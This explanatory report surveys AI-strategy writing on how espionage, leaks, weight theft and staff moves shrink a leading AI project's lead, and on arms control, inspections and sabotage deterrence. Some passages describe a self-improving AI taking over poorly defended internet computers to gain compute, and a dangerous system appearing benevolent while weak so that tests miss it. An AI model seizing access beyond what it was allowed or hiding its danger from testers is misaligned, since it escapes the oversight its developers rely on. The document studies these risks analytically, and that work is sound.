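# Espionage, leaks and the leading AI project's lead: what strategic writing before 2022 assumed, and how it has held up

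## What a lead is and how it can be lost

In writing on AI strategy, a project's lead is the time a rival would need to reach that project's current position. The leading project is the laboratory, company or state programme closest to building the most capable AI, and a follower is any project behind it that is trying to match it. If a follower will need a year to match the leader's current system, the lead is one year, however large or small the difference in ability between their systems is now.

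Between about 2008 and 2021, a small group of researchers tried to work out what would happen if one project came close to building very powerful AI before anyone else. Much depended on how long the project's lead was, and spies, leakers, departing employees or imitators might shorten it. Since no such AI existed, the researchers argued from economics, game theory and the history of nuclear weapons.

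Three organisations recur in this report. The Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, was a research centre at the University of Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Later that year it published as a book the debate between the economist Robin Hanson and its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky. More recently, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed on MIRI's behalf that states halt dangerous AI development by treaty. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, was founded in 2015 with openness as part of its public identity.

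Much of this writing came from an overlapping group of people. Carl Shulman was at the Singularity Institute when he and Armstrong compared a race to build AI with the race to build the atomic bomb (Shulman and Armstrong 2011). Two years later, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), a Future of Humanity Institute report, modelled such a race mathematically. Agreement between two of these texts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected people had written them.

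### Why the lead seemed to matter

One reason a lead mattered was that it could give a project time for safety work. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, noted that several authors wanted regulation to slow the whole field and give researchers more time to make intelligent machines safe. Regulation requires governments to act, probably together, but a project with a long lead can slow down on its own.

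Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that slowing down might be indispensable, because part of the mechanism for controlling an AI system may depend on the details of that system. Developers could not then build or test that part until the rest of the system was finished. If this work took, say, six months, a project with rivals close behind would have to skip it or risk being overtaken by a less careful one. A lead also lets a project use safety measures that make its system slower or less capable, at least for a while.

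The other reason was power, and it rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion. In Shulman and Armstrong's account, this begins once AI programs can substitute for humans in almost every field, including AI research. Progress then speeds up as AIs design their successors. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It is fast if it lasts days or less and slow if it lasts years or decades. The wiki entry *AI Takeoff* also gives years or decades as the length of a "soft" takeoff.

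Shulman and Armstrong observed that a state slightly behind in military technology can ordinarily still deter an attack with its older weapons, including nuclear ones. But once the leading state's intelligence explosion was under way, a rival only a few months behind could fall many technological generations behind. They thought a gap of that size would be much more likely than any single technological advance to let the leading state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

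Bostrom calls superiority on this scale a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines the term as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom argues that the faster the takeoff, the more likely the leading project is to get such an advantage.

A project with such an advantage might use it to form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a tyranny, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten. Bostrom considered a singleton a plausible outcome wherever one agency obtains a decisive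 lead through AI, because that agency could then stop others from catching up.

Whether a long lead is good depends on who holds it, because the time a careful project needs to finish its safety work would also let a ruthless one make its position permanent. Shulman and Armstrong listed permanent totalitarianism among the possible results of a national monopoly, and Bostrom granted that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation does too.

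Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissenting passage to Grace's summary, doubted that a lead could grow so large. New technologies, Christiano pointed out, usually spread across the world, or in wartime at least across a country or coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everybody else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and considered this conceivable but unlikely.

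The spread Christiano had in mind is diffusion, the movement of a technology from its originator to others by any route, lawful or not. Shulman and Armstrong thought one project's chance of pulling away depended on the balance between how fast it grows internally and how fast its technology reaches others. Most of the later disagreement is about that balance.

### The routes by which a lead shrinks

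What a follower gains depends on which part of the leader's work it obtains. The developers of a current AI system start with ideas, such as a new algorithm or a better way of preparing data. They write code to implement these ideas, then train the model by running the code on many chips over large amounts of text or other data. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. A follower that has only the ideas must still write the code and train the model, while one that has the weights needs only the chips to run the model and people who know how.

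| Route | What travels | What the follower must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Ideas, often code, sometimes weights | Computing power, data and engineering skill; with published weights, only the means to run the model |
| Staff moves | Ideas, and know-how that nobody has written down | Computing power, data, new code and the rest of a team |
| Leaks | Anything from a rumour that a method works to code or weights | Everything the leaker left out, which may be nearly all of it |
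| Technology theft | Ideas, code or weights | For ideas and code, computing power, data and skill; for weights, the means to run the model |
| Reverse engineering of a released product | The product's visible behaviour, from which outsiders infer how it works | Its own code and computing power, most of the data, and a lot of skill |
| Independent rediscovery | Nothing, or only the news that something works | The idea itself, code, data, computing power and skill |

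Ideas ordinarily spread between AI developers openly, without spying. Bostrom described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as regularly presenting their latest work at conferences and posting it online, sometimes with the source code. He counted the movement of staff and interns as another important way for ideas to spread. Publishing an idea does not eliminate the originator's lead, though. Others need time and effort to copy the idea and put it to work, so the originator may still have an effective monopoly for a while. If all developers had the same algorithms or code, Bostrom expected the main remaining differences between them to come from unequal access to computing power and data.

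Leaks and theft can move the same material to different people. A public leak may reach every follower at once, but the insider chooses what comes out. A rival that steals can target what it lacks and keep the benefit to itself. The usual precedent for theft is the Soviet atomic test of 1949, four years after the first American one. Shulman and Armstrong note that it benefited from extensive espionage and infiltration of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium.

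The theft of weights has no close parallel in that history, because the thief gets something closer to a finished bomb than to its design. It also hardly figures in the early discussion. Bostrom's 2017 list of things a developer might be open about covers source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, but has no separate entry for weights. Still, a stolen model only brings the thief level with the leading project as it was on the day of the theft, and the gap opens again unless the thief can do its own research or steal again.

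Reverse engineering is hard to prevent because a company can stop publishing and vet its staff, but it cannot sell a product without letting people use it. One form that matters a great deal for recent AI is distillation, in which a follower trains its own model partly on the outputs of another developer's model and so acquires some of that model's abilities.

No security measure can stop a follower from rediscovering a method independently. A project can at most conceal that it has succeeded, but this may help more than it seems to, because a follower who learns that a method works knows which of several approaches to fund.

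### Taking a rival's technology and learning how far along it is

Technology theft means taking a rival's ideas, code or trained model without permission, as when a spy copies the instructions for a training run. Intelligence on capabilities means learning how far along a rival is without obtaining its technology. For example, a spy might learn that the rival's newest model can do the work of a senior engineer, or an analyst might conclude the same from public test results.

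Spies can steal technology, which shortens the lead directly, or gather intelligence on capabilities, which at first changes only what the projects decide to do. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, no technology changes hands, but the danger of an AI disaster still rises when teams know one another's capabilities. A team that sees a rival just behind it has a reason to cut its precautions.

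That result does not hold everywhere. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that revealing rivals' capabilities can lower or raise risk, depending on whether states discover that they are far apart or close together. A state that learns it is well ahead knows it can be careful. Theft cannot reassure the leading project in this way, because anything the follower steals can only narrow the gap.

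Bostrom suggested that openness about capabilities could make a state more likely to nationalise the leading project, because officials would see when and where to step in, whereas openness about science and source code could make this less likely, because the work would spread too widely, and across too many borders, for one government to take it over. A stolen copy in a foreign laboratory would presumably have some of the same effect as open science and source code.

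In practice the categories overlap. Anyone who steals a rival's code also learns roughly how far the rival has got, and learning only that a method works both reveals something about the rival's capabilities and saves some research. It is useful to classify information by whether the follower uses it to build something sooner or to make a different decision about risk.

### An illustration: twelve months ahead, six months of safety work

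The numbers in this example are invented. A leading project is 12 months ahead of its only serious follower. It has just finished a system that it thinks is too dangerous to use as it stands, and it needs 6 months of safety work, during which it makes no other progress. If the follower gets nothing through espionage or leaks, it builds an equivalent system in month 12, 6 months after the safety work ends.

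Suppose instead that everything the leading project learns reaches the follower after 3 months, and that the follower can use it at once. The follower then has an equivalent system in month 3, so the usable lead falls from 12 months to 3, which is too short for the safety work. From month 3 to month 6, the follower holds the same dangerous system and may not intend to do any safety work.

If the follower still gets the information after 3 months but needs another 9 to buy chips, collect data and get unfamiliar code to run, it has a working system in month 12. The usable lead is again 12 months, which is long enough for the safety work, and the follower has gained nothing over working unaided.

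The arithmetic behind all three cases is short. Write U for the time the follower would need unaided, d for the delay before the information arrives, and b for the time the follower then needs to build from it:

usable lead = the smaller of U and d + b

If d is 3 months, the project has time for 6 months of safety work only if b is at least 3 months. Security measures lengthen d, while shortages of chips, data or skill lengthen b, and a project can rely on either. If it publishes everything immediately, d is zero and only b protects its lead. If a thief takes the weights, b may shrink to days, and the lead then depends almost entirely on how long the project kept the thief out.

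Intelligence on capabilities affects the calculation through U. A follower that learns only that it is 12 months behind gains nothing to build from, so d and b do not apply. But it may respond by dropping safety work. If that saves it 5 months, U falls from 12 to 7, and the leading project's margin shrinks from 6 months to 1, even though the follower has obtained none of its technology.

The example assumes that every month is worth the same, which would not be true during an intelligence explosion. On Shulman and Armstrong's assumptions, a leading project that used its 3 months to press ahead instead of pausing might finish them several technological generations in front. A lead too short for the safety work could therefore be long enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

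## 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could keep its insights to itself

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued publicly about the balance between growth inside a project and diffusion out of it three years before Shulman and Armstrong's paper. In November and December 2008, they debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that nobody else would catch up, an event they nicknamed "foom". MIRI's later collection, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), adds the transcript of a live rematch. Dai and Crowley's wiki entry of the same name dates the rematch to June 2011 and mentions a further post by Hanson in 2014.

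The debate was more about economics than espionage. Hanson used "leaks" to mean any way competitors learn about one another's work.

### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and occasionally a set of tools improves together unusually fast. UberTool believes it has found such a set and plans to spend millions improving it over many rounds. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements in house and uses them to make its own developers more productive. It reveals what it has built only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

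Hanson thought the nearest real case was the work of Douglas Engelbart, the American computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of rapidly improving tools, and he then led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. The team invented the mouse and developed hypertext and networked computers. In 1968 it demonstrated many of these to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The team looked as well placed as any group to pull away from the world by improving its own tools, but Engelbart lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

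Hanson did not think that Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. Most tools need a few key insights and also thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tools. On this view hoarding has a price, since outsiders who never see a company's tools cannot improve them. (Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later argued that a leading project might gain by hoarding even in a slow takeoff.)

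The Engelbart case is better evidence about growth than about secrecy. People with excellent tools for making tools did not become radically more productive, even at making tools. But Engelbart showed the tools to the whole profession, so we can't tell from this case how the team would have fared if it had kept them to itself.

### Leaks as a safeguard

Four days after introducing UberTool, Hanson published "Friendliness Factors", a list of fifteen conditions that decide how far the best of several competing firms will outdo the others. The eighth is information leaks. The more competitors can find out about others' efforts, Hanson writes, "the more the best will be copied, reducing variance". Variance here means the spread in quality between the competitors' products. The ninth is shared standards, which make leaked information easier to understand and use. The list also includes legal barriers,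 which may stop competitors from sharing information.

Hanson used the list to explain why the winners of major transitions had become less dominant over time. The form of life from which everything on Earth descends seems to have eliminated all trace of any other, but the winners were much less dominant when farming and industry arrived. Hanson attributed this mainly to "info becoming much leakier", partly because people had come to share more standards. Hanson found this encouraging, and argued that anyone who fears that one competitor will dominate the next great innovation should want more leaks. In a later post, Hanson suggested that leaks might reduce inequality between AI projects even if they did not try to cooperate.

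This reverses the concern that a leak will deprive a careful project of time for safety work. The two views are about different dangers. Hanson distinguished the danger that the winning project would treat the losers badly from the danger that the AI would turn on its makers, and asked which of them Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky chose the second without hesitation. Leaks reduce the first danger by spreading power, but they help with the second only if the people who receive the technology are at least as careful as those it leaked from.

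Yudkowsky accepted all the factors on Hanson's list, including leaks, and proposed some more. One was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further production. Another was whether the competitors share values and expect smooth rewards, or are racing to reach a "Holy Grail" first. Yudkowsky wrote that Engelbart had good reason to share the mouse with fellow scientists, while AI projects with different values have less reason to cooperate. So both men agreed that leaks shorten leads, but they disagreed about how much would leak and whether it would leak in time to matter.

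### Yudkowsky's case for fast growth inside one project

Yudkowsky explained the difference between Engelbart's team and a self-improving AI by comparing them to investors. Someone who buys one bond and spends the interest receives the same sum every year. Someone who reinvests the interest earns more each year than the year before. If y is total earnings, t is time and m is a constant, the first investor's earnings follow y = mt. The second investor's follow

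dy/dt = my, and so y = e^(mt) when the starting sum is 1,

which is exponential growth. Engelbart had in effect bought a bond that paid little interest. The team's inventions made its engineers somewhat faster, but not by enough to produce further inventions that would speed them up again.

An AI that could improve its own design would put all its gains into further improvement. Yudkowsky illustrated this with computer chips, whose speed had been doubling about every eighteen months. He guessed that giving Intel's chip designers computers from ten years in the future would shorten that to perhaps seventeen months, because the designers' own thinking was the bottleneck. But if the designers were themselves simulated on the chips, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second would take nine months, the third four and a half, and an endless series of doublings would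 fit into three years. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and expected physical limits to stop the process. He used it to show that steady progress by human researchers cannot be used to predict how progress will go once the researchers speed up too.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky concluded that an AI's recursive self-improvement should either peter out or explode. Gradual growth would require diminishing returns at exactly the right rate. The essay also describes ways growth might jump. A slowly improving AI might calculate that its planned changes would take fifty years, and then rent a large amount of computing power or take over poorly defended computers on the internet. The largest jump would come when the AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it.

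*Hard Takeoff* draws its evidence from biology. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have fairly similar brain anatomy, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. Natural selection took around five million years to enlarge the brains of human ancestors fivefold, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Yudkowsky thought this only lightly suggested that general intelligence has a threshold beyond which small changes bring very large gains.

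One reader of *Hard Takeoff* asked why Yudkowsky did not estimate m, since the same equation describes slow and fast growth, and no special value of m separates them. Another objected that Yudkowsky could not rule out a gradual takeoff while saying that nobody can calculate a takeoff's path. Yudkowsky answered that the range of speeds at which humans could keep up is narrow, and that an AI would probably fall on one side of it or the other. This is a reasonable argument for being uncertain about the speed, but a weaker one for expecting an explosion, since an AI could also fall on the slow side.

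By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the question as one about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further a mind improves when it uses its gains to improve itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the book's last chapter, is about these returns. Growth inside a project depends on them, and neither debater had measured them.

### Would one AI's improvements be any use to another?

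Fast growth alone would not give one project a lead if its improvements reached everyone else at once. Yudkowsky thought they would not, mainly for technical reasons. In 2008 nobody could buy a database of ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI program. Programmers could sometimes get raw data, but each program had to do its own learning. If two AIs saw an apple for the first time and each formed a concept of it, they would in effect have written their thoughts in different languages, even if they ran the same code. Improvements to the code would be even harder to pass between programs with different designs. Yudkowsky wrote that as long as AI projects remained so different, "any self-improvements will definitely stay put, not spread".

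Yudkowsky allowed one exception for abstract insights, such as a new general algorithm, which would be easier to transfer and might be well worth selling. But he argued that an AI able to understand and install such an algorithm could already do AI theory, and by then the takeoff should have begun.

Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that nearly every technology starts out in many styles and then converges on one that later seems obvious. He wrote that visionaries' prototypes are incompatible because each visionary starts afresh, while commercial developers work much harder to match standards and share sources. His example of how AI might be shared was Cyc, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that developers could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He argued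 that an AI would need a great deal of content, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that accumulate content together.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were describing trade between different AIs. Yudkowsky gave good reasons why one AI might not be able to sell its improvements to another with an incompatible design, but they don't show that its owners could prevent a theft. A thief who copies a whole AI also gets the design that its knowledge and improvements fit. The argument also doesn't cover an employee who moves to a rival and rebuilds the system there.

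### Growth inside against flow out

The disagreement can be put as a comparison of two times. Suppose that a single number measures a project's ability. Let T be the time in which the leading project doubles it, and D the delay before a follower has obtained what the leading project knows now and put it to use (the earlier d + b). If the follower makes no progress except by copying, the leading project's ability exceeds the follower's by a factor of

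2^(D/T)

If the follower is three months behind, a leading project that doubles its ability every year is only 19 per cent more able. One that doubles its ability every month is 8 times as able as the follower, and one that doubles it every week is about 8,000 times as able.

Hanson expected T to be about as long inside any one project as outside it, because most of what helps a project improve comes from other people. Yudkowsky expected T to fall to days or less once an AI was improving itself. Neither estimated D, although the result depends on D as much as on T.

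Yudkowsky took the comparison furthest in an essay about nanotechnology. He imagined several states racing to simulate human researchers on computers, with one succeeding a day before the rest. If the simulated researchers ran at ten thousand times human speed, they would do more than a year's work in an hour, and could spend it on making themselves faster. Rivals who learned of a discovery fifty minutes late would be almost a year of research behind, so a spy would have to pass on discoveries very quickly for them to be useful. The leading state could publish its methods, but it would have to trust its partners not to withhold techniques of their own.

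Yudkowsky used this scenario to argue that races become less stable as projects depend less on outsiders. He did not believe in it as a forecast. Engelbart needed Intel for chips and the electric company for power, and could not improve either from inside the laboratory. A project that made its own factories and researchers would not have this limit. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson would be right if each group got most of its research from other groups, because a 50 per cent advantage in one place would then not compound very far. He acknowledged that computing had gone that way, and that no country or company had ever turned a lead in computers into lasting supremacy.

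The historical evidence on the two sides therefore conflicts less than it seems. Human abilities hardly leaked to chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy the human brain, whereas farmers and manufacturers could and did copy their neighbours. An AI project run by people is more like the farmers, since its rivals employ people with similar training. A self-improving AI might be as hard for rivals to copy as humans were for chimpanzees, but its project would first have to keep its secrets through the stage when people were running it.

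### Few insights are not necessarily easy to keep

In Yudkowsky's picture, a few insights play a large role, which is partly why a single project might have all the important ones. The project might still be unable to keep them to itself. He and Hanson had discussed a closely related question ten years earlier, in a mailing-list exchange preserved in Yudkowsky's *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998). Hanson wrote that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was plainly not the case, he argued, progress must depend on many little insights that take years of reading and experience to acquire.

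Yudkowsky replied that the essential insight of general relativity can be written down in two sentences but takes years to understand. A short idea can still be useless to a reader who lacks the science behind it.

Hanson meant the page as an argument against the importance of big insights, but it also bears on secrecy. The fewer insights a project depends on, the more it stands to lose from one disloyal employee, who could memorise a single page and walk out with it. If Yudkowsky's answer is right, the secret is safe only from people without the right training. Researchers at a rival laboratory have already spent years on the background, so the two sentences may be enough for them. If progress depends on thousands of small insights, no single leaker can carry them all, although they may leak gradually as staff move and products reach customers.

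Yudkowsky's own account of human evolution also implies that the few insights are less decisive. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another of the 2008 essays, attributes the human advantage over chimpanzees to a cascade of improvements, each leading to the next. If AI develops the same way, a follower that steals the first insight still has to work through the later improvements, unless it steals a system that already has them.

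So Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the project to keep its crucial ideas secret from the time its researchers have them until the AI is improving faster than anyone can copy it. That period might last weeks or years, and a fast takeoff afterwards would not protect the ideas during it. Yudkowsky later drew up security standards for AI projects.

### The two positions in hindsight

Hanson has largely kept the same view. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes a restatement in which he expects the world economy to go through a transition of roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries. Afterwards it may double every few months, instead of every fifteen years or so as now. He argues that growth has been steady because single innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy. The two men still disagree widely. A reader's comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*,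 a review of how the debate's predictions turned out, puts Hanson's probability of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky's above 99 per cent.

Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning, in which networks learn from large amounts of data, greatly surprised him by producing capable, general AI much faster and earlier in the 2010s than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. This progress came largely from human researchers who trained bigger networks on more data, rather than from an AI that rewrote its own code. It also left the leading projects dependent on chipmakers who supplied their rivals, much as Engelbart had depended on Intel.

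Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right on the technical question of sharing. Feeding data into a general architecture worked far better than Hanson thought possible, and hand-built databases like Cyc contributed little. But the data was mostly human writing, and Hanson had told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humans already know. Designs also converged, as Hanson predicted, and most leading language models are now variants of one architecture, the transformer.

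Yudkowsky was right that AI systems would mostly do their own learning instead of buying knowledge from one another. In the discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one participant suggested that developers had not combined language models to pool their knowledge because the models had learned from nearly the same enormous body of text, so there was little to gain. Yudkowsky had expected separate learning to keep improvements inside one project, but when every project can collect much the same text, a follower can acquire most of the same knowledge without taking anything from the leader.

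## 2009 to 2011: Arms control and spying between rival state projects

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued mostly about firms and research groups. Carl Shulman's 2009 paper, *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, turned to states, which can also spy on one another, sign treaties and go to war. It addressed a dispute over whether regulation could slow AI down. Enthusiasts for an intelligence explosion said it could not, because countries would compete, and some cited failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman described ways that intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons.

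One difference is that an intelligence explosion could upset the balance of power so badly that leaders might agree to limits they would otherwise refuse. Another is that AI could help enforce limits on AI. Fairly simple programs could search data from mass surveillance and wiretapping for signs that somebody was building a more advanced system.

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) expected governments to take over AI development eventually, unless it surprised them, moved to a safe haven or stayed hidden. Citing Shulman's paper, Tomasik thought private projects would find it harder to hide as government surveillance improved. In the discussion under the online version, one participant noted that Shulman's paper also suggests lie detection and other advanced transparency measures, but wondered whether governments would tolerate them. Unlike spying, lie detection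 between states works only if each lets the other question its scientists.

### How months become generations

Shulman and Stuart Armstrong returned to the subject in a 2011 extended abstract. They imagined a state setting up an "AI Manhattan Project" so that it alone would have advanced AI for a while, perhaps only for months, and could use it to speed up all its other research.

A lead of a few months might matter a great deal if AI sped up research enough. If it made research a hundred times faster, to take an invented figure, three months would produce as much research as 25 years at the old pace. A rival that started its own intelligence explosion three months late would then face an opponent with weapons 25 years more advanced. If research were only twice as fast, the same three months would produce six months' worth, too little to make a noticeable military difference.

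The argument also depends on one state getting there months before the others. As evidence that this could happen, Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that the first five nuclear powers tested bombs three to eight years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and that spies had helped the Soviet Union with its test. If the leading state in AI had even a fraction of that time, and AI sped up research enough, it could secure a monopoly with far less spending and loss of life than the United States would have needed to keep its nuclear monopoly.

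This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Shulman and Armstrong say elsewhere in the same text that AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware, while a bomb needs rare materials and large specialised equipment. If so, followers should catch up with the leader sooner than the nuclear powers did. Shulman and Armstrong left open whether growth inside a project would outpace diffusion out of it, and the dates of the nuclear tests can't settle that question.

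They also expected a race to cause accidents. A disaster would harm everybody, while most of the benefit of coming first would go to the winner, so each state would have a reason to take more risk than is good for them collectively. For example, a state could give its AI more computing power and let it work too fast, or in too many copies, for people to supervise closely. Tests beforehand might not reveal the danger, since a dangerous system could seem benevolent while it was weak. States that underestimated or did not care about the danger would tend to get ahead.

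### Why cheating would be hard to catch

Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. One more nuclear power is a limited threat to countries that have nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. An AI able to start an intelligence explosion would endanger every state, either through an accident or by making its owner dominant.

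The features that make an agreement valuable also make it hard to enforce. AI brings large economic and humanitarian benefits long before it becomes dangerous in this way, so an outright ban would need strong evidence of a very high risk in the near future. Checking compliance would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout each country's territory. States can punish a nuclear violation afterwards, but a state that secretly started an intelligence explosion might become too strong to punish.

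Inspections therefore have to be fast as well as thorough. They protect the other parties only if

time to detect the breach + time to respond < time the violator needs

Suppose a violator needs 12 months to get from its first breach to an intelligence explosion. If its rivals take 5 months to notice the breach and another 4 to agree on a response and carry it out, they act with 3 months to spare. If the violator needs only 6 months, rivals working at the same speed act 3 months too late.

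Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might solve the enforcement problem by giving some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. Those powers could then enforce safety rules on everybody and allow the world to "go slow" from there. This solution would come only after somebody had won the first part of the race, so it would not help the states still competing in it.

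Other writers doubted that an agreement would restrain anyone. Tomasik quotes Ted Greenwood, an arms control specialist, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue at the time. Tomasik nevertheless thought a race between two governments might be safer than one among a dozen private developers, because two governments can at least negotiate.

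### The case for letting rivals look

If monitoring under a treaty makes states safer, spying without a treaty might provide some of the same safety. Shulman and Armstrong did not make this argument in 2011. They mentioned espionage only as something that helped a follower, and treated monitoring as one of the burdens of an agreement. Others have made parts of the argument, usually while discussing something else.

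Spying can support arms control by revealing cheating. Tomasik called verification a historical weak point of nuclear arms control, because a state that cannot check on its rival may keep its promise while the rival builds weapons. He listed better verification among the ways to avoid an AI arms race. A spy inside a foreign laboratory could provide some of that verification, and a government that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat.

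Observation can also correct exaggerated fears. A reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay about what atomic spying implies for AI, argued that a project with no information about its rivals would have to assume they were at least as far along as it was. It would then spend as little on safety as it could justify, and might consider drastic action against them. Any lead it had would be no use, since a project can slow down with confidence only if it knows it is ahead.

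States can reach the same pessimistic conclusion without any evidence that a rival project exists. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, the philosopher David Chalmers reports asking cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether their government would try to prevent the creation of very advanced AI. The consensus was that it would not, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create it first.

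The third piece is about surprise. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, considers limited monitoring between the United States and China that would warn each of what the other was doing. Warning makes surprise less damaging, even if it cannot prevent a breach. A looser version of the idea, which has also circulated online, is that if both countries leak and spy enough, neither can pull far ahead unnoticed, and they may be more willing to accept formal inspections because they have so few secrets left. That version relies partly on technology theft to keep the race close, whereas the other arguments need only intelligence on capabilities.

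The author's reply to the reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* distinguished secrets about a project's techniques from secrets about what it has achieved. If rivals know roughly what a project has achieved but not how, they can judge the size of its lead without spies, and espionage would only shrink the lead and make the two sides more hostile. The reader asked how anyone would arrange honest and credible disclosure. Spies are one answer, since a government may believe its own agents when it would discount a rival's announcement.

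Companies now disclose a good deal by selling their models, which anyone can then test. But a state worried about a sudden breakthrough wants to know about the systems a company hasn't released, which customers can't see.

### Access that also helps thieves

Anyone who can see enough of a project to judge how dangerous it is can usually see something worth stealing. In discussing the prospects for military AI arms control, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) drew on political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why states resist monitoring. Inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses or valuable technology, so even a state that intends to keep an agreement has a reason to refuse them.

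AI makes this problem worse. The same chips and nearly the same software can serve a hospital, a bank or a weapons laboratory, so an inspector who sees only the outside of a data centre learns little about its purpose. And because civilian companies do so much of the work, looking inside would expose commercial secrets as well as military ones.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that AI espionage would, on balance, probably increase existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Its reasons are that spying makes rivals more hostile, tells them more about one another and narrows the leading project's advantage. The concern about information comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 race model, in which knowing more about rivals raises the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that such information can also lower it.

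The reader questioned the first reason too, because even allies spy on one another and governments expect it. The author agreed that governments hardly react to spies they already assumed were there, but thought that discovering a spy they hadn't suspected in a sensitive position would increase hostility a lot. The third reason seems the strongest where spies take technology, but it does not apply to a spy who reports only that the rival is two years behind.

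### What a frightened government might do with the news

Learning that a rival is close can also provoke an attack. Most race models leave this out because their players can only choose how careful to be. The economist James Miller wrote imaginary orders from an American president for the book *Singularity Rising* and posted several of them in the discussion of Tomasik's essay.

In one of them, the Chinese project has only twenty software engineers, and the president does not expect the CIA to get inside it. The president considers proposing that each side monitor the other, but realises that both would build a fake project for show and continue the real one in secret. Since neither side can see what the other is doing, the president orders the American team to hurry. Miller's scenario supports the view that ignorance of a rival's work causes haste, but the decoys show why an invitation to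 inspect might not remove that ignorance.

In another scenario, the Chinese project is large enough for American spies to have found it. They report that it will finish a few months before the American one, and the president orders the air force to bomb it. The spies prevent a surprise and replace a worst-case guess with a fairly exact estimate, as advocates of mutual observation would want, but the president orders the attack because of that estimate.

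In the worst of Miller's scenarios, American spies know that China is about to activate an AI, but they cannot find it. The American team judges that the AI has a 20 per cent chance of destroying mankind. The president telephones the Chinese premier, who denies that the project exists and probably thinks the warning is a trick. The president then orders a strike with a thousand hydrogen bombs, because a smaller strike would probably not stop a project whose location is unknown.

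Miller chose the numbers that determine how these stories turn out, but the stories do show that more information need not make a race steadily safer or steadily more dangerous. The president in the last story would have had no reason to strike if the spies had learned less, and a much smaller attack would have been enough if they had learned the location. A trusted inspector might also have persuaded both leaders that the warning was true.

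### 2025: Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (an AI entrepreneur) based a proposal for peace on roughly this kind of attack. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state racing for AI dominance threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of its AI, because losing control would endanger everybody and keeping it would let the state threaten other states' survival. Those states therefore have good reason to stop the project, and they can do so by means ranging from covertly degrading a training run to physically damaging the data centre.

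Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state refrains from bidding for dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. Unlike the surprise attack in Miller's story, the threat of sabotage is supposed to be so well understood that nobody has to carry it out.

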